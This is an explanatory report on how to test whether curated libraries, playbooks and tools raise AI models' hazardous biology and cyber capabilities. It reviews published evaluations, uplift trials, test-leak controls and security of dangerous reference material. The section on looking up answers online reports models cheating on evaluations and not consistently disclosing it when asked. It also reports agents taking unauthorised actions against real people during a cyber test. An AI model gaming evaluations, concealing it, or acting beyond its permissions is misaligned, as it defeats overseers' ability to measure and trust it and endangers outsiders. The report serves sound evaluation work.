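OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method before it finished the gpt-oss experiments. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, three were requests for information and one was a proposal for reducing the risk.

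METR says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight. The model card, which gives only a combined count for all the outside reviewers, says OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations.

OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation and two of its six on additional tests. It declined a reviewer's suggestion to keep the best of several attempts in every evaluation, because it expected limited further gains.

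OpenAI would consider only recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which probably ruled out building a serious specialist library. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the review before publication. METR reports that it removed one reference to an unpublished draft as a result, but that its conclusions didn't change.

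METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not yet passed the expert baseline. A modest improvement in debugging protocols could therefore have mattered more to the model's classification than a large improvement elsewhere. Outsiders can't work out how large an improvement was needed, because OpenAI didn't share the thresholds it told METR it had set in advance. METR's main remaining complaint was that these thresholds weren't shared.

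OpenAI's threat model also left out an important kind of sharing. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights. METR wasn't asked to assess that case. A shared library or playbook raises the same problem and takes fewer resources to produce.

### Scores with and without tools

The gpt-oss model card does contain some properly paired results, though for ordinary tests and not hazardous ones. OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b with and without tools. The card describes two standard ones, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and on the programming contests the models had a terminal. These are the scores at the highest reasoning setting:

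| Test | 20b, no tools | 20b, tools | 120b, no tools | 120b, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 74.2% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 10.9% | 17.3% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.7% | 98.7% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2230 | 2516 | 2463 | 2622 |

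On three of the four tests, the small model with tools beat the large one without them. The small model also gained more from tools than the large one each time, which narrowed the gap between them, whereas curated playbooks often widened the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. On the science questions, however, tools closed only 31% of the gap to the large model's unaided score. The small model also needed enough reasoning to benefit from tools. At the lowest reasoning setting, the terminal cut its programming rating from 1366 to 1251.

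Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from participants finding the answers online. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online.

Companies tend to publish hazardous biology scores with tools but no matching scores without them. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had search and research tools for knowledge tests and several specialist tools for longer agentic tasks. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79 and 0.91. Anthropic did not publish a run without the specialist tools, so readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview would have scored above 0.80 without them.

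The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests how precise such a comparison would need to be. Anthropic had changed how it runs a test of virology questions with images, to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version and 0.59 under the new one, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55. The models' order reversed although neither had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and a gain of three or four points from a library would be just as hard to interpret.

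Adding a library to the tests might not change which safeguards Anthropic applies to its strongest models. The company already treats these models as possibly able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. A library could still matter for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, and it could matter a great deal for a smaller model that scores just below the lower threshold.

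The published evidence on chemistry is weaker still, consisting mainly of experts' opinions after working with the model. Of three chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Three opinions with no comparison group can't show how much of the difference came from the model, the experts' questions or the material they brought.

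Anthropic also gave five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone experienced in using language models, 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a strong model with search can supply much of what a specialist would. But every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how well the non-specialists would have done with only a good library.

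### Models trained without hazardous text

Strong models may already contain most of the information in a library. *Deep Ignorance* (2025, revised for a 2026 conference) examines the opposite case, in which the developer has tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that software had filtered to remove hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. On a biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they did no better than chance when the question didn't list the possible answers.

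The missing knowledge was hard to restore through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after their main training. The researchers concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The makers of the public dataset they used reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests.

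To test whether the models could use information they were given, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. The models answered them closed-book, and then open-book with the relevant passage in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version, so the filter had removed the facts without removing the ability to understand them in a passage.

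The result is much weaker evidence about what a model could do with a real library than about the limits of closed-book tests. Each prompt contained the passage that answered the question, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in hand. The models did not have to search for documents or combine them. They were also small and lacked the usual training to follow instructions, so a larger filtered model might make better use of a library.

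Circuit breaking, a second safeguard, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when a chosen topic comes up. Filtered models with this safeguard did badly even on the open-book test. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with the open-book passages. An evaluator who tests further training and open-book passages separately could therefore conclude that a model is safe against each and miss that it is vulnerable to the combination.

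Filtering had a much smaller effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss than on the models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The effect may have been smaller because the halved datasets still gave the model a lot to learn from. A closed-book test should be less misleading for a model like gpt-oss, because the model still has much of the knowledge in its weights.

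### Trials with people

Three trials have compared people with and without a model on hard biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues set novices computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a laboratory. The trial in the Mythos Preview card tested biologists with PhDs, who had to write a detailed protocol for a published but difficult virology procedure.

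| Trial | Participants | What the comparison group could consult | What the others also had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Web search without AI answers, and other ordinary sources | Several 2025 models, including one that writes research reports from the web | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Web search, Wikipedia, YouTube, and forums they could read but not post in | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 6.6% completed the main tasks without a model, 5.2% with one |
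| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists | The internet | Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview | Protocols were significantly better with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone |

The first trial's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

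Models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with models scored 0.253. Testing only the models would have overestimated what these novices could achieve, at least until they learned to use the models better.

For one long virology task in this trial, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the model's advantage disappeared. The comparison group scored 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. This fits the idea that a document and a model can substitute for each other, as in the first version of the antique clock example.

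It is only one task, though, and the trial had several faults. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, the models sometimes refused to answer, and nobody had given the models the paper. The trial also had no group without the paper, so it can't show how much the paper itself helped. In terms of the clock example, it measured *L* (people with the document) and *B* (people with both), but not *N* or *M*.

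The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus, and they received goals but no procedures. Only nine of the 153 completed the main sequence, four with models and five without. With so few completions, the results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

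The partial results were somewhat better for the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

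Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Many of the participants' difficulties were probably practical ones that a written library wouldn't solve either. The models also often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, which required detailed analysis, not just a list of steps. A large gain on written questions is therefore a poor guide to success in a laboratory, at least for novices using models from 2025.

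Unlike the other two, Anthropic's trial also tested the model without a person and with more tools. Each protocol could contain up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran Mythos Preview by itself five times with expanded tools, to see whether better software would fix problems that had arisen with human participants. These runs averaged 4.0.

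The difference of 0.3 is too small, and five runs are too few, to show that the extra tools helped. Anthropic also changed two things at once, removing the biologist and adding the tools. The tools may have made up for the missing biologist, or neither may have mattered much. Running the model alone, with only ordinary search, would have separated the two effects.

### Comparisons nobody has reported

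None of these studies and system cards reports comparing a curated library with ordinary web search on a hazardous task. The gpt-oss study used a browser, *Deep Ignorance* put a single passage in the prompt, and Anthropic gave its models search together with other tools. In the experiments on ordinary topics, curation added a lot to web search or almost nothing, depending on the questions, so we can't use those results to predict its effect on hazardous tasks.

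They also don't report how a weaker model with specialist documents or playbooks compares with a stronger model without them. A developer deciding whether to publish a small model's weights would need this comparison most, but for now has to extrapolate from tests on cardiology or spreadsheets. The gpt-oss paper includes suitable models, but it retrained the weaker one and gave both a browser.

None of the trials with people compared a group given only a curated library with a group given the same library and a model. Measuring marginal risk requires both groups. Adding them to a computer-based trial would be fairly cheap, but adding them to a laboratory trial would be much more expensive, since a laboratory trial with 153 people was already too small to measure the effect of the model alone.

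## Keeping tests with added material valid and safe

Anyone who runs the missing comparisons will need a library that doesn't give away the answers, because otherwise a high score shows little about the model. They will also have to guard the library, since a good one on a hazardous subject could do harm if someone stole or published it.

### Answers in the library

Suppose an examiner tests whether a model can diagnose faults in ships' pumps, and gives it a library that happens to include last year's answer sheet. If half the questions are repeated, a high score mostly shows that the model can find the sheet. A playbook can also give away answers, for instance by naming the exact file to open or the number to enter.

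Li and colleagues took several precautions against this in SkillsBench. Contributors had to write playbooks independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or their own experience. A playbook could not contain a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it. An AI agent checked submissions for such leaks, and a maintainer then spent at least half an hour on each one that passed the automated checks. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed the whole process, which also covered faults other than leaks.

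These checks are better at catching copied answers than subtler help. Li and colleagues found that, in the ten tasks with the largest gains, playbooks often supplied details such as the file format the marking program required. A specialist might well know the right format, so this isn't necessarily a leak. But real projects have no marking program, so that part of the gain may not carry over to them.

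The rules are harder to apply to a reference library, which is useful because it contains answers. Banning every document that contains an answer would remove the Fincantieri manuals, which any engineer at the shipyard would use. Asking how each document got into the library makes more sense. The library can fairly include a manual that the shipyard already owned, but not a page that someone wrote or chose after reading the exam.

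The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, had to make a similar distinction. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a cybersecurity test whose instructions originally told models not to look up any information about a software flaw. Human researchers often download and read a program's source code, so the new instructions allow that but still forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw. Test designers could likewise include general reference works in a library and leave out write-ups of the particular task.

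Some leaks can be found only by reading the records of the runs. METR's 2024 guidelines discuss the related problem of models that memorised a solution in training. Signs of memorisation might be long word-for-word quotations of an existing solution, or a high score despite poor reasoning. In a test with a library, the second sign is more useful, because a model may quote a manual for good reason.

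A developer could also misuse this kind of review by dismissing successes as leaks to lower the score, since a lower score may mean weaker safeguards. METR therefore doesn't accept a high score as sufficient evidence of memorisation. For other suspected false successes, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if it has a clear bug or people now find it much easier than before. An answer sheet in the library would presumably count as a bug.

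### Tuning and final testing

Evaluators can also accidentally add answers to a library. If the model fails question 12 and they add a document that covers it, the score will rise, but perhaps only on that question. This is overfitting, which means adjusting a set-up so closely to particular tasks that the improvement doesn't carry over to new ones.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning and reporting on the same data as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Where possible, it wants evaluators to divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

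- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the tasks, for improving the prompts and other settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30%, which evaluators use only for the final score and don't look at while tuning.

With 200 tasks, the sets might contain 5, 140 and 55. Evaluators could add documents and rewrite playbooks while working on the 140 tuning tasks, then stop making changes before they open the 55 final tasks. Tasks that depend on the same rare document should go in the same set, because a document added to fix a tuning task could otherwise give away the answer to a final one.

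The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Hazardous fields can have very few tasks. Even SkillsBench has only seven in cybersecurity, so a 30% evaluation set would contain two. With so few, it is probably better for specialists to build the library without seeing any of the tasks, as SkillsBench's contributors were supposed to do with playbooks. Evaluators could then use nearly all the tasks for the final score.

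Overfitting can also make a model look less capable than it is. A playbook written for the tuning tasks may mislead the model on other tasks. If evaluators suspect this, METR suggests also testing a less closely tuned version. If the model scores higher on the final tasks with that version, the extra tuning lowered performance, and the lower score would be the wrong one to compare with a capability threshold.

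### What caused the gain

Suppose a model solves 20 of the 55 final tasks without a library and 29 with it, a gain of 16.4 percentage points. If evaluators had used a different set of 55 tasks for each score, the second set might have been easier. With separate sets, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +35 points, so evaluators couldn't rule out that the library had no effect.

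If they used the same tasks both times, they can also count how many changed. Say the library turned 12 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. With *f* tasks fixed, *b* tasks broken and *n* tasks in total,

standard error = √(*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

This gives 6.7 percentage points, and a 95% range from about 3 to 30. The gain is probably real, but its size is still uncertain. The paired runs also show that the library worsened results on three tasks, which you can't see from the two averages alone.

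Pairing rules out differences between the tasks, but it doesn't show that the library's contents caused the gain. A library also gives the model more text, and often a search tool and an instruction to look things up. SkillsBench lacked a control for this, and Li and colleagues recommend comparing playbooks with irrelevant text or ordinary documentation of the same length. If ordinary documentation helped as much as a playbook, little of the gain could be attributed to the playbook's procedures.

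Irrelevant documents can lower a model's score, so using them as the control can exaggerate how much relevant documents help. Shin and Kim's small models did worse with documents on the wrong subject than with none, so the right documents added 65 points compared with the wrong ones but only 52 compared with none. A developer setting a safety margin for tests without a library needs the 52-point figure.

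Controls require extra runs, and a developer may not need them to decide on safeguards. If a model crosses a capability threshold only because the playbook included an instruction to check its work, it has still crossed the threshold. Controls matter more when a developer wants to predict how a different library or playbook would affect the model's performance.

### Looking up answers online

The network advises switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it. This makes cheating harder but also makes the test less realistic, because almost anyone who misused a model would be online.

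The risk that models will look up answers seems to vary a lot between tests. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. NIST defines cheating by its effect on the measurement, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. Models succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, and by finding newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. The highest rate of cheating, 4.8%, was on a test where models crashed the target system instead of exploiting the specified flaw. Switching off the internet wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

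Scale AI found a much larger effect. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. The low rates in CAISI's own records therefore may not hold for a test whose answers are easy to find.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the British institute checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. Unlike CAISI's figures, these include failed attempts and other kinds of cheating, such as attacking systems outside the task, so the two sets aren't comparable. When asked, the models didn't consistently disclose what they had done.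 AISI therefore reads the records of its capability tests by hand before publishing results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them.

Internet access can also put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which the institute had left internet access on to imitate a capable attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it no longer allows models internet access by default, and evaluators must now justify it.

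As a compromise, CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline but lets models in its cybersecurity tests install software packages and visit approved sites. In CAISI's records, models used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. A short list of approved sites could preserve much of that use, though CAISI accepts that full access may be the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do.

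### A fixed, closed library

Evaluators can also disconnect the model from the internet and give it a fixed set of documents. SkillsBench partly does this. It stores the playbooks inside each task's isolated environment, and each task specifies whether the model may use the whole internet, a list of named sites or no network.

A closed library solves much of the lookup problem. Evaluators can search it for leaked answers once, before the test, while on the live web they have to check each page as the model finds it. Every model gets the same documents, and another team with a copy of the library can repeat the test a year later.

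The main drawback of a closed test is that the model can't look elsewhere when the library lacks something. A real user could search for a newer document, try another website or ask someone on a forum, so the test may understate what that user could achieve. It could also overstate it, because curators remove unreliable pages and correct passages are easier to find in a small collection.

A large frozen collection of web pages, such as CompactDS, would restore some of the difficulty of searching, but it would be harder to check for answers and would still go out of date. For most purposes, a closed library seems good enough for the main test. Evaluators could then repeat some tasks with access to approved websites, read the records of those runs, and see how much the restriction changed the score.

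### When the library is dangerous

Leaking a library of hazardous knowledge is worse than leaking exam questions, which the examiner can replace, because the library could help people do what the test was designed to warn about. Even if all its documents were already public, specialists would have chosen and checked them, which a beginner can't do. People could also use the library with any model, including those they have already downloaded.

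A leak would be worse after a successful test, because the test would confirm that the library works. This risk is hard to avoid because a library closer to what a skilled attacker would want makes the test more realistic but also increases the damage a leak could do.

Evaluators also have to protect copies of the library's passages, as well as the original files. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs, including everything that went into the model, so the logs of a test with retrieval contain passages from the library. If evaluators use a second model to look for cheating, as CAISI does, that model receives the passages too. And if the tested model runs on its developer's servers, evaluators have to send the passages there. A closed network prevents an agent from posting passages online, but it doesn't prevent an employee from accidentally leaking the logs or someone from stealing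 them.

Published guidance covers dangerous outputs more than dangerous reference material. The Frontier Model Forum recommends isolated test environments, harmless substitutes for harmful tasks, careful selection of participants and containment of dangerous outputs. It doesn't discuss leaked reference libraries, but the same precautions would help.

### Harmless substitutes

A proxy task is a safer task that calls for abilities similar to those needed for the dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum says that simulations of serious threats often rely on proxies because a full test would raise legal and safety problems. The biology benchmarks it lists include LAB-Bench, which consists of practical research tasks. For a test with added material, evaluators could choose a demanding but harmless procedure and supply its ordinary manuals, which would endanger nobody if they leaked.

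However, the gain measured in a proxy field may not carry over to the hazardous field. In version 1.1 of SkillsBench, playbooks raised scores about three times as much in natural science as in mathematics. A developer who used one as a proxy for the other would set a margin far too large or too small.

Choosing a proxy is especially hard if the developer has filtered hazardous text out of the training data. A library might then help the model much more in the hazardous field than in a harmless one it already knows well, even if a human expert would consider the two fields similar.

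Simulations can also make a project look too easy. The Frontier Model Forum points out that giving participants a clear goal, materials and a laboratory removes some of the obstacles attackers would face. It also cautions that low scores may reflect a poor design or too few participants. Proxies are therefore most useful for testing whether a model can follow specialist documents at all, and for comparing models. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

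### Restricted access

Evaluators who need the real library can limit who handles it. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on unseen data in a sequestered environment, to keep test data out of training sets. The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, but a government institute could use a similar arrangement for a hazardous library, testing models where the library is held so that developers never need a copy.

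One shared library would also be cheaper than a separate one at each company, and would leave fewer copies to guard. But one theft would expose the whole collection, and any mistake in it would affect every company's results.

Outsiders would find it harder to notice such mistakes. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, where people discovered that agents could find later versions of the code in a project's history. Records of earlier runs were public, so researchers could work out how much this had affected the leaderboard. With a secret library, only the few people with access could do the same. An independent body could check the library and publish a statement, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for other sensitive details, but a few reviewers will probably miss things that a large community would catch.

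### What to publish

When evaluators can't share the records of their runs, CAISI suggests that they still publish the test configurations and explain how they looked for cheating. It has commercial secrets and private benchmarks in mind, but the advice also suits hazardous material. A public report on a test with a secret library should include at least the following:

| What to publish | What readers can judge from it |
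|---|---|
| Scores with and without the material on the same final tasks, with the number of tasks and runs and the range of uncertainty | How large the gain was and whether it could be due to chance |
| Whether the material was a library, a playbook, specialist tools or a mixture | What kind of help produced the gain |
| How many specialists built it, how long they took and which tasks they had seen | Whether an attacker could build something similar, and whether answers may have leaked |
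| How evaluators divided the tasks and when they stopped changing the material | Whether they may have overfitted |
| What internet access the model had and how staff checked for cheating | Whether the model may have looked up answers |
| Whether the tasks were real or proxies, and why any proxy was suitable | How far the result applies to the hazardous field |
| What the developer withheld and who else examined it | How much readers have to take on trust |

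The report should leave out which documents helped most, because that would guide anyone building their own library. Excerpts from the runs could reveal the same thing. Publishing the overall gain also carries some risk, since it shows attackers that a library is worth having. But experiments on ordinary subjects have already made that fairly obvious, and governments and other developers need the figure to set their own margins.

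Developers can also write down their methods and scoring rules before a test begins. The Frontier Model Forum says this helps prevent them from adjusting the criteria afterwards, but may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover design flaws only once they start. For a test that outsiders can't repeat, writing the plan in advance still seems worthwhile, provided the report lists any later changes and the reasons for them.

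In the example with 55 final tasks, a developer could report that the model solved 20 tasks without the library and 29 with it, gaining 12 and losing 3. It could add that six specialists spent a month building the library without seeing the final tasks, and that a government institute had searched it for answers to those tasks. Readers would then know a good deal about the test without learning what the library contained.
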